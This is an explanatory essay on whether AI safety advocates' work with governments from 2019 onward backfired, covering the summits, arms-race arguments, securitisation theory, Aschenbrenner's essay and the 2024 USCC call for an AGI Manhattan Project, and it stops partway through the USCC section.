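# Did the AI safety community's work with governments backfire?

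## What did the AI safety community seek from governments, and what would count as backfiring?

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, advocates, funders and forum writers who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Many come from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good, or from online rationalist forums, whose members have long debated the dangers of AI. They most fear artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and the far more capable superintelligence that might follow. People could lose control of such systems, or use them to build weapons that kill on a huge scale. Since about 2019, a growing part of the network has worked with governments. Its members have founded think tanks, briefed ministers, proposed rules and trained people for government jobs.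 Since 2024, they and their critics have argued over whether this work backfired.

### Why the community went to governments

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the community's work, recommended a grant of $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on security and new technology. The foundation explained its reasoning in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019). It expected demands for government action to grow if AI kept advancing, and thought that large funding decisions or regulations could do great good or great harm. It also thought that national-security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents, and that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make arms races and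 hasty first strikes more likely. The foundation therefore funded CSET partly to discourage the kind of race that critics now blame on the community.

The foundation also wrote that it worried CSET might draw attention to the link between AI and security and so bring on heavy government involvement, especially regulation, too early. It described arms races as a danger that good advice would reduce, but never as one the advice might cause. Yet CSET's first listed goal was to assess technology around the world, particularly in countries of interest to US policymakers, so studying rivals was part of its remit from the start. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency, and its lead analyst had followed Chinese science for the CIA. CSET grew quickly, reporting more than 50 full-time staff and over $100 million in total funding for 2019 to 2025.

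There was not much to join beyond CSET. AI governance was a new and relatively neglected field, as the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) wrote in *AI Governance*, and few people had worked out what governments should do. Luke Muehlhauser (2023) offered a concrete list in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. He had investigated the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy and also sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic, but he wrote in a personal capacity. He proposed that the US government license the training of frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), track advanced chips and license large clusters of them, and require safety tests, some by independent auditors. He also proposed strict security against theft, reports of AI incidents, clearer liability for harm, and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly.

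The policies Muehlhauser left out matter as much for the later quarrel as the ones he included. A year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidies for US chip-making and public money for AI research, but by April 2023 he weakly expected them to do net harm because they would probably bring powerful AI sooner. He saw both pros and cons in the export controls on chips that Washington had already imposed. He also warned that any of his twelve ideas might turn out net-negative. This is one man's list, but it is evidence against the crudest version of the backfire claim, which is that the community asked the US government to race. The more serious version is that the community's work had effects nobody in it asked for.

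### From the surge of 2023 to the doubts of 2024

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, politicians suddenly wanted to understand AI. Anton Leicht recalls in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that policy organisations worried about frontier models saw an opportunity and put a great deal of work into it. Politicians knew they understood little about the technology, and an expert who could explain it could include a warning in the explanation. Leicht's main example of this method working is Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, who met prominent safety advocates repeatedly. Sunak's government hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and founded the first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

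The organisers at Bletchley limited the meeting to about 100 people from some 30 countries, including China. The resulting declaration acknowledged serious risks from frontier models, and the governments commissioned an international scientific report on those risks. Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety. In December, EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Safety advocates had pushed mainly for rules on general-purpose models. At a second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing the most serious risks of their models. *AI Regulation Takes Backseat at Paris Summit* reports that governments and companies also agreed to define "red lines", thresholds of risk that would call for an international response, at the next summit, in Paris.

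Some in the community had a strategy that depended on this sort of progress. As *Have we already lost?* (2026), a retrospective on one of the community's forums, reconstructs the plan of mid-2024, voluntary commitments and red lines would buy time, and researchers would use that time to make AI systems help with the technical problems of safety. (One commenter objected that this was the plan of one circle and never of the whole field, which is a fair warning against treating the community as a single actor.)

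By the end of 2024 the plan already looked doubtful. SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, had failed and left behind an organised opposition, and Donald Trump had won the presidency. Writing that December, Leicht thought the political opportunity had been too small for what advocates had tried to achieve.

### The Paris summit, February 2025

France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. President Emmanuel Macron presented France as a place to build AI and announced more than €109 billion in investment. About a week earlier, some hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had published the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley. The organisers put the discussion of it in a back room. Researchers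 and companies presented their work on security threats and safety frameworks at sessions they had hurriedly arranged in hotels around the city, according to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025). Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for Macron, dismissed existential risk as "science fiction", according to *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, in the newsletter Transformer.

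On the second day, JD Vance gave his first speech abroad as US vice president. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025, has the transcript). His four main points were that American AI would remain the world's standard and the US the partner of choice, that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that the administration would keep AI on a path that created jobs for workers.

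Vance's most widely repeated line was "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories. He promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips, and told foreign governments that the US government would not accept tighter rules on US technology firms. He also said that the people who ask for safety rules are very often companies that already lead the market, and that politicians should ask whom the rules would benefit. Peter Wildeford (2025), in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, replied that the big technology companies generally lobby against regulation. Vance left before the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke.

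About 60 countries and regional bodies, including China, signed the closing statement, but Britain and the United States refused. The British government thought it provided too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that US officials had earlier insisted that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) is only partly consistent with that report. It cites UN resolutions and makes sustainability a priority, but it does not mention catastrophic risk or loss of control, and it sets no red lines. The signatories did commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing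 cooperation on safety, so Transformer's claim that the Paris summit ignored the earlier promises "entirely" is slightly overstated.

Advocates took this hard. Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both spoke of a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, said it almost felt like an attempt "to undo Bletchley". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that the hope of international coordination through the summits now seemed dead. They had some reason to see a turning point. The summits were a rare forum in which the American and Chinese governments discussed extreme risks together, and the new American administration had just disowned the subject at the Paris summit. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that the community had arrived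 expecting governments to respect the process begun at Bletchley, and that "many of us, myself included" had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing.

Wildeford was calmer. He agreed with much of Vance's speech, was glad that Britain and the US had not signed, and expected the mood to change again by 2026. He also pointed out that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI had published safety frameworks in time for Paris, as companies had promised in Seoul, though the French company Mistral had not published one.

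None of this explains why the mood changed. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone lists new governments, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI as possible reasons, and the community need not have caused any of them. France, which set the agenda in Paris, also had its own industry to promote. But Leicht had noted two months earlier that the fight over the AI Act seemed to have left the French government bent on obstructing safety efforts. If that is right, some of what happened in Paris was a response to the community's earlier work.

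### Insiders and opponents

The people who say that things went wrong do not all want the same thing. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Wildeford, Mowshowitz and Whittlestone share the community's goal and write as participants. *Have we already lost?* is written from the same position. Leicht takes the risks seriously and wants safety policy to succeed, but he writes about "the safety movement" as a critical adviser at some distance from it.

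Opponents also wrote about Paris. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought Vance had delivered a welcome reset, as the title of *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* suggests. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* objected only that the US and UK had not signed the statement, which would have sealed the marginal place of "speculative" risks. Both were pleased with the result, so neither is reporting a backfire in any useful sense. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) offers a different sort of outside criticism, warning that rushing AI into use with lower safety thresholds may weaken the US against China, when the rush is meant to strengthen it.

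An admission like Ó hÉigeartaigh's deserves more weight than an opponent's satisfaction because it goes against its author's interests. But insiders who have spent years trying to influence governments may overestimate their influence, whether good or bad.

### What backfiring means

The AI safety community wanted to lower the risk of catastrophe from AI, so its work with governments backfired only if it left that risk higher than it would have been had the community kept away. If the work made no difference to the risk, it achieved nothing but did not backfire. Nobody can observe what the risk would have been without the work, so every verdict depends on a judgement about what officials, companies and rival states would have done anyway.

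A plan can fail without backfiring. *Have we already lost?* concedes that many of the community's governance plans failed, but that is compatible with R₁ being equal to R₀, or even a little below it. Leicht's 2024 essay comes closer to claiming that the work backfired. He doubted that the push for regulation had made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely, and he added that it had created an organised, well-funded opposition and damaged the standing of leading figures, harms that doing nothing would have avoided. His main conclusion, though, compares the community's work with a different strategy. He argued that the community should have concentrated on building expert institutions such as the safety institutes and left binding rules for later. If he is right, the community could have chosen better, but that does not show that it did worse than it would have by doing nothing.

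### Four charges

Critics tend to conflate four accusations. The first is that warnings about the power of AI fed a race by making governments and companies build it faster. The second is that states came to see AI as a strategic asset, and so put it into weapons and intelligence work and claim power over the companies that make it. The third is that the community became so closely tied to Democrats and to regulation that Republicans turned against AI safety itself. The fourth is that the community's support for measures such as chip export controls made agreement between the US and China less likely.

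Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. A state that takes control of AI companies might slow them down. Export controls might worsen relations with Beijing and still hold back Chinese AI, which would make the race less close. A political party can reject safety rules because it dislikes the people who proposed them, without having formed any view about superintelligence. The claims also require different evidence. Evidence of a faster race would be budgets or plans that changed because of the warnings, while evidence of a backlash would be politicians who had been open to safety measures but dropped them once they became associated with the other side.

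Vance's speech is a good test case because people cite it as evidence of almost every kind of backfire. It fits the charge of backlash, though a new administration hostile to regulation in general might have said much the same. It is poor evidence that the community's warnings started a race, because Vance compared AI to the steam engine and said it would "never replace human beings", which a politician convinced by the warnings about AGI would be unlikely to say. China signed the statement that the US rejected, but the reported American objections had little to do with anything the community had done about China.

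The race charge and the backlash charge are in some tension, since the first requires officials who believed the community and the second requires officials who dismissed it. They can both be true only if governments accepted that AI is powerful but ignored the warnings about danger, or if different officials took away different messages. Something like this happened in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before the US Senate. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. *AI regulation is unsafe*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the exchange to argue that even very successful advocacy can end up serving purposes the advocates never had.

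## How could warning a government about AI lead it to build AI faster?

Anyone who warns a government about advanced AI is claiming both that it will become extremely powerful and that it is dangerous. Advocates cannot argue that AI is dangerous without also advertising its power, because only a very powerful technology could kill everyone. But officials can believe one claim without the other, as Senator Blumenthal's exchange with Sam Altman suggests. An official who believes AI will be powerful but doubts that it is dangerous has a reason to want it built sooner, and in their own country.

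Suppose a government is deciding whether to speed up its AI development. If it holds back, a rival may get ahead, with probability p, and being behind would cost it L. If it speeds up, it adds q to the probability of a catastrophe that would cost it C. On this very simple model, the government speeds up if

pL > qC.

Advocates hope their warning will raise officials' estimates of q and C, but it also raises their estimate of L, because falling behind matters more if the technology is decisive. If officials accept only the claim that AI will be powerful, L rises, the right-hand side doesn't change, and the warning has made a race more likely.

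Even officials who fully believe the warning may decide to race. The q in the model is only the risk that their own haste adds. If American officials expect China to build dangerous AI whatever they do, they will think restraint removes little of the danger, so q will be small however terrible C is. Chinese officials can reason the same way. Each side's preparations then give the other more reason to hurry, which political scientists call a security dilemma. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a model of AI competition that combines this dilemma with features of a patent race, such as the advantage of being first. The same review covers Barnhart's work on the Space Race, in which prestige drove the competition, so a state may race without fearing for its survival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that a race could also end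 in war, and that analysts since Thucydides have treated shifts in power as a cause of war.

The history of nuclear weapons suggests why people who accept a danger may still do little about it. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) is a journal article about how nuclear weapons became entrenched. Its author's forum summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, reports that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. They saw it as a worry for the distant future that they could do nothing about. Politicians with only a few years in office seem to take the same view.

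The summary also borrows an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, who compare AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one below, except the top rung, which explodes and kills everyone. Nobody knows where the top is, so climbing one more rung can always seem worth the risk.

### Landau-Taylor's argument

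Ten days before the Paris summit, Ben Landau-Taylor argued in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) that people who warn about AI had already sped up its development once and were about to do so again. Landau-Taylor studies industrial economics at the research firm Bismarck Analysis and had known the rationalist community for years. He does not expect superintelligence soon and thinks nobody has a sound argument for any date. His political argument does not depend on that opinion, because it concerns what people do once they believe the warnings.

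Landau-Taylor begins with the AI companies. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, donated to Yudkowsky's research institute (now called MIRI) and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to the cause, also invested early. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, and months later they helped found OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic, citing ideas about AI safety. From 2015 to 2022, he says, leaders of the AI safety community also openly backed a pipeline that sent talented researchers to these companies.

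The connections are good evidence that the community helped particular companies start. They are weaker evidence that powerful AI arrived sooner, because Google and Facebook were already hiring neural network specialists for commercial reasons by 2013. Landau-Taylor does not say how much later the breakthroughs would have come without the warnings. Some readers accepted his conclusion without that estimate. One reply to his essay, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed that the movement had achieved the opposite of its goals and sparked an arms race.

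Landau-Taylor also says that people saw this coming. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them then the head of MIRI, why it would help to raise awareness of AI when this might inspire people to build it. Both knew the argument and agreed that they might make things worse, but as he remembers it, neither gave a reason to think the benefits would be larger. He admits that the argument was wrong in one respect. He and others had imagined a sprint against credible foreign projects, on the scale of the Space Race, but what followed was competition for profit between American companies. His account therefore supports the idea that warnings can inspire people to build AI, but the predicted race between rival states had not happened when he wrote.

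He predicted that if lobbyists convince Washington that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies, the US government will "drive research and development for military purposes" rather than regulate AI to a halt. It had done so, he said, "every time" in the past hundred years that someone convinced it a powerful new technology was important. He expected the same researchers to move to military laboratories and talk about safety there as they had at the companies. In that case, even strict regulation would only move the work from companies to the state.

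Warnings about AI may not lead governments to build it in the way they led people to start companies. Thousands of people heard the warnings in the 2010s, and it took only a handful of them, with money, to start a company. A government has to reach a decision through agencies, legislators and courts that can block one another, and it can ban or tax a technology as well as build it. But only one powerful government has to act on the claim that AI will bring power before the others have something to fear.

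In a thread named after the essay, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, several readers on the forum LessWrong thought that Landau-Taylor had misunderstood why advocates want to slow AI down. He assumed that they were waiting for American institutions to improve, and objected that those institutions are getting worse, so a delay could leave AGI to a less competent government. He would rather see people repair institutions in general. One reader replied that most people who talk about buying time want it for technical AI safety research, which accumulates whether or not governments improve. Another said that few policy organisations were seeking a pause, and that they usually wanted transparency, more safety research, groundwork for international agreements and slower progress in China. The Effective Altruism Forum reader who had accepted the charge of an arms race still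 thought that slowing down was worthwhile, because AI would probably do limited damage before it did anything worse, and people would need time to respond.

These are good answers to Landau-Taylor's case against delay, but they don't address his prediction. If warnings lead a government to fund a military crash programme, advocates lose the time they wanted, however they meant to use it. One reader in the LessWrong thread wrote that the community had mostly stayed away from governments until two or three years before because it worried about military use. CSET was an early exception.

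### Does the United States always militarise a powerful technology?

"Every time" is a strong claim, because the prediction holds only if the US puts military money into powerful technologies, fails to restrain them, and speeds up their development with that money.

The history of funding mostly supports Landau-Taylor's view. The army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Pentagon paid for much early computing and for the network that grew into the internet. The US also developed germ weapons from 1943 until 1969. Genetic engineering is a clear counterexample, because its main federal funder was a civilian body, the National Institutes of Health, which in 1976 issued safety rules for the research it paid for.

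The record on restraint is more mixed. President Nixon renounced germ weapons in 1969, and in 1972 the US signed both the Biological Weapons Convention and a treaty with the Soviet Union that limited missile defences. In *Nathan Sears* (2023), Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, calls the limits on missile defence an excellent example of cooperation between great powers. He doubts that the convention was a success, because the Soviets cheated and launched the largest biological weapons programme ever. In both cases the superpowers had developed the weapons before they agreed to limit them, so the agreements offer little reassurance to people who think the first superintelligence could be fatal.

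The comparison with the bomb is weakest on speed. No company was going to build an atomic bomb in 1942, but companies were already spending heavily on AI when Landau-Taylor wrote. One LessWrong reader put the spending at $200 billion a year on making AI more capable and $0.1 billion on making it safe. The reader argued that a government that began to care about both could multiply spending on safety many times over, but not spending on capabilities, which already rivalled the US military budget (though by the reader's own figures that budget was four times larger). The point about proportions is fair, but it assumes that officials would care about both, and Landau-Taylor's main argument is that they would not. A government can also speed up AI without spending much, by removing rules or helping companies get electricity.

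Another reader in the thread disagreed most with the essay's sentence about military research. The reader wished the community had not believed that claim ten years earlier, when it took its warnings to Silicon Valley, because technologists are more likely than soldiers to think that machines should replace people. At least one article suggests that military writers can understand the whole warning. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Marine Corps University's press, Zweibelson (2026) expects AI to exceed human ability within a decade or less and argues that conventional military frameworks cannot contain or manage it. But the article doesn't show how the military will spend its money, and Zweibelson concludes that war needs a new philosophy.

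Landau-Taylor predicted what a government would do if the AI safety community convinced it. Heavy military spending on AI after January 2025 would therefore support his prediction only if the officials responsible were persuaded by the community's warnings, and not by rivals' progress or by the companies selling the technology.

### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Securitisation theory, developed by scholars known as the Copenhagen School, gives a more careful account of how an audience can take a warning in a direction the speaker did not intend. As E-International Relations describes it, someone first presents an issue as a threat to the existence of something valuable, which theorists call the referent object. If an audience accepts the claim, leaders can break the normal rules of politics and take emergency measures. Balzacq and his co-authors give the example of George W.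 Bush, who persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use. Saddam had no such weapons, but the belief helped make a war acceptable.

The referent object, meaning the thing to be protected, is usually a state. When it is something larger, such as humanity, scholars speak of macrosecuritisation. The AI safety community attempts this when it says that AI itself threatens everyone. The natural emergency measures would then be a halt to development or international control. But an official can accept that AI is a matter of survival and still see the nation, rather than humanity, as the thing to protect. The threat is then China with powerful AI, and the natural emergency measure is a crash programme to build it. Both views rest on the same claims about what AI will be able to do, so the community's arguments that AI threatens humanity can also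 be used to justify a crash programme.

Governments hear from AI companies as well as the AI safety community. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents that OpenAI, Google and Amazon all appealed to national security when the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025. It argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they treat choices about regulation as questions of national survival, and almost no argument for regulation can win. The companies had their own reasons to make this appeal, since they would have benefited from looser rules even if no one had warned about superintelligence.

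The theory may also direct attention to the wrong evidence. In *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, McDonald objects that it focuses on the speech of dominant actors and the moment when they intervene. A search for one decisive speech would miss slower changes that could matter a lot for AI, such as agencies hiring staff, signing contracts and getting used to thinking of AI as theirs.

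### Sears's ten threats to humanity

The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears used the theory in his doctoral thesis to ask why states so often fail to act against threats to all of humanity. He considered ten cases and counted four as successes or partial successes: efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter (the global cooling that smoke from a nuclear war might cause). The six failures were international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later campaign to declare a climate emergency, biodiversity loss, and AI. Sears died in March 2023, before the Bletchley summit, so his verdict on AI does not take it into account.

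Sears studied three of the cases in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014. In the abstract reprinted in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, an obituary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he explains the outcomes as a contest between a story about humanity's security and one about the nation's. Only the great powers can act for humanity, since there is no world government. Which story they adopt depends on how stable the distribution of power is, which domestic groups have influence and what they want, and what leaders believe about the threat. Macrosecuritisation fails when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

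This is discouraging for the AI safety community because two of the three conditions were already unfavorable. China's rise has made the distribution of power less stable, and the domestic groups with the most influence over AI policy include companies and armed forces that want to build AI. Advocates can mainly hope to change the third condition, what leaders believe. If Sears is right, leaders may become convinced that AI is enormously important and still treat it as a matter of national security rather than a threat to humanity.

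It is unclear how much the ten cases can show, partly because scholars disagree about which ones succeeded. Uchaev (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, finds that no attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons has worked, though Sears counted two nuclear cases among his successes. Belfield would remove biological weapons from the list of successes. The great powers also gave up relatively little in the successful cases. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons let the existing nuclear powers keep theirs, Nixon gave up germ weapons when he had a nuclear arsenal to rely on, and chemical companies could find substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer. States may simply agree to give up things they can do without, and say afterwards that they did it for humanity.

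Rivalry between great powers could produce both the national story and the failure to cooperate, which would make the choice of words a symptom rather than a cause. Sears partly allows for this, since the distribution of power is one of his three conditions, but we cannot tell from his cases how much a different choice of words would have changed. If material pressures decide the outcome, the AI safety community's warnings did less harm than critics say, and better warnings would also have done less good than the community hoped.

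Some people in AI policy think treating AI as a national security issue can produce restraint. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that this is the most effective framework for dealing with AI. It proposes a system modeled on nuclear deterrence, in which states deter one another from dangerous projects by threatening to sabotage them. States would also keep AI chips away from rogue actors and make more chips at home. Scholars who build on Sears's work would reply that deterrence is how states came to live with the bomb indefinitely. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that failing to put humanity's survival first will eventually defeat even the narrower aim of national survival.

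Presenting AI as a threat to humanity rather than to the nation does not remove every danger, because a government could still misuse the emergency powers it claims. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) note that Sears saw security largely positively, as a way to make politicians treat these risks as urgent. Belfield was more wary, and thought that declaring an emergency might be necessary to get states to cooperate but that leaders could also use it to justify illegitimate or counterproductive policies.

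### The lessons of the atomic scientists

People in this debate most readily cite the physicists behind the atomic bomb as a precedent, but they draw opposite lessons from it. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), which argues for a US government AGI project, Leopold Aschenbrenner proudly compared his circle to Leo Szilard, Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller. His critics pointed out that Szilard and Oppenheimer had helped create a weapon they then failed to control.

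In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped write. They told him that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. The US government eventually built the bomb, continuing the work after it learned that the Germans were nowhere near having one and after Germany had surrendered.

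Szilard and Einstein's letter to Roosevelt is the best single example of a warning that led to a weapon, but it doesn't fully match the charge against the AI safety community. Szilard and Einstein asked Roosevelt to speed up the research, whereas Muehlhauser asked for restrictions in his 2023 list. The letter is therefore evidence of how a government may respond when experts ask it to hurry. The scientists' position after 1945 is closer to the AI safety community's, because by then many of them were asking for limits.

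Leading scientists, and even many politicians, called for international control of atomic energy or for world government. But Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered either idea, according to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946, failed partly because the US already had the bomb, and the Soviets would not agree to stop developing one until the Americans had given theirs up.

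The most useful lesson from the physicists is about timing. Most of them began to campaign only after the Manhattan Project, when the government needed them less and had a weapon it did not want to lose. The AI safety community started before any state had superintelligence, so no state had to give up an existing advantage. This is a reason to warn governments early, and it is evidence against the view that the community should have kept quiet.

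*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* describes the general problem, which scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people disagree about whether it is dangerous, so they do not control it. By the time they agree, armies, companies and alliances have come to depend on it, and it is hard to remove. Advocates who wait until officials are ready to believe in the danger may find that they can no longer change much.

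If the AI safety community had stayed silent, governments would still have heard from others that AI would bring power. AI companies have good reason to tell governments that their products will decide the balance of power, and less reason to discuss the chance of losing control. In the simple model, officials who hear only from the companies will raise L and leave q unchanged, which is the outcome Landau-Taylor blames on the warnings. His criticism applies most strongly to advocates who stress how powerful AI will be and trust officials to infer the danger. Some in the community are tempted to go further and promote safety as a way to compete with rival powers. One reader of his essay on LessWrong suggested persuading the US government to join a race to make AI safe, on the grounds that politicians naturally see everything as a struggle between powers.

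## Did the community's writing lead to calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI project in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that the AI safety community shared and debated. On 19 November a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a crash programme to build AGI. Within hours, some people on the Effective Altruism Forum were blaming themselves. This episode allows the most direct test of the charge that the community's warnings contributed to a race, because we have the essay, the official proposal and a commissioner's explanation of where the proposal came from.

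### What Aschenbrenner argued

Aschenbrenner came from the community. He had worked for the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived foundation run by effective altruists, and then for OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI far more capable than people. He also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to his biography at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), so he had a financial stake in his forecasts.

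In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the essay's chapter on China, Aschenbrenner wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". His main illustration was the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition had roughly as many troops and tanks as Iraq, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It lost 292 soldiers and killed between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqi soldiers. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. He thought the leader might even be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used.

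He thought Chinese companies were well behind and did not say that China was already racing, but he believed it had a clear way to catch up "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI". China could make large numbers of slightly outdated chips and build power stations faster than the United States, having added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the US has in total. It could then steal the best algorithms from American companies, whose security he considered dreadful. His most urgent demand was to lock down the companies' laboratories.

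Aschenbrenner also presented the race as a safety measure. He argued that with a two-year lead, the US could stop for six months at a dangerous moment or put much of its computing power into safety research and still be ahead, whereas a lead of only two months would force it to rush. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because any government that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see what it stood to lose by coming second. Once the US was clearly going to win, he argued, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules against the spread of dangerous weapons.

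Aschenbrenner was in effect claiming that q, the risk a government adds by hurrying in the simple model of racing, is negative for the United States, because hurrying produces a lead that gives the country time to be cautious. That holds only if the government slows down when it is ahead, and if the safety problems can be solved in the time gained.

At the end of the essay's argument, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. In a passage quoted in Manifold's prediction market *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, officials ask around 2026 or 2027 whether they need "an AGI Manhattan Project". He also plainly thought the project should happen.

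### What his critics in the community said

The most detailed reply appeared on the community's forums that summer. In it, a critic drew on Sears's thesis and accused Aschenbrenner of encouraging leaders to put the nation's security ahead of humanity's. By the critic's count, Aschenbrenner's essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. Of its seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to the danger of AGI to humanity as a whole, while three refer to a race with China. The critic thought Aschenbrenner was helping to create the world he claimed to be predicting.

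A word count shows little more than emphasis, and Aschenbrenner did write at length about losing control of AI and new weapons of mass destruction. The critic's other argument is better. Governments can require safety tests and fund technical standards through ordinary politics, but a Manhattan Project needs an emergency to justify it. Once officials believe that the nation's survival depends on being first, they will find it very hard to pause for six months, even with a lead. If that is right, the US would never use its lead to be cautious, and q would be positive after all.

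Readers of *Situational Awareness* were divided. One said it had persuaded them that national security was the most promising route, and that they now felt chastened. Another was moving towards Aschenbrenner's view, because Republicans such as JD Vance seemed to associate AI safety with the left and might listen to security officials instead. A third, who had joined the community about ten years earlier, thought the community would once have shunned anyone who wrote such a piece. These comments make it hard to treat Aschenbrenner as either a typical member of the community or an outsider.

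Early in 2025 a student of international relations published a broader critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, aimed at Anthropic's Dario Amodei as well as Aschenbrenner. The student pointed out that most wars are limited, and that the US lost in Afghanistan despite having an economy nearly 1,200 times larger. This does not really answer Aschenbrenner, who was thinking of one great power disarming another, and the student conceded that technology is critical in a total war. The student argued more convincingly that a US attempt to dominate everyone through AI could drive other states to unite against it and make China hurry. The student also proposed treating only some uses and releases of AI as security problems, such as its use in weapons and the unrestricted release of powerful models, rather than all progress in AI.

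AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* describes a "Manhattan Trap". If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as supporters of a race believe, China would be rational to see an American project as a threat to its existence. Aschenbrenner had written that the incentives for first strikes would at first be "tremendous", but he still thought a large American lead was safer than a close race.

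### What the commission recommended

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects national security, according to the page for the USCC's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024). The commission can advise but cannot make policy. Cleveland (2024) said in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* that its members approved the 2024 report unanimously.

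The first of the 32 recommendations in the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The list defines AGI by two quite different standards, as systems that are "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive ..." and that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The commission wanted Congress to authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted Congress to have the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the Pentagon's purchasing system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. The recommendations call for an inquiry into safety testing of consumer products from China, but not for any safety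 testing of AI.

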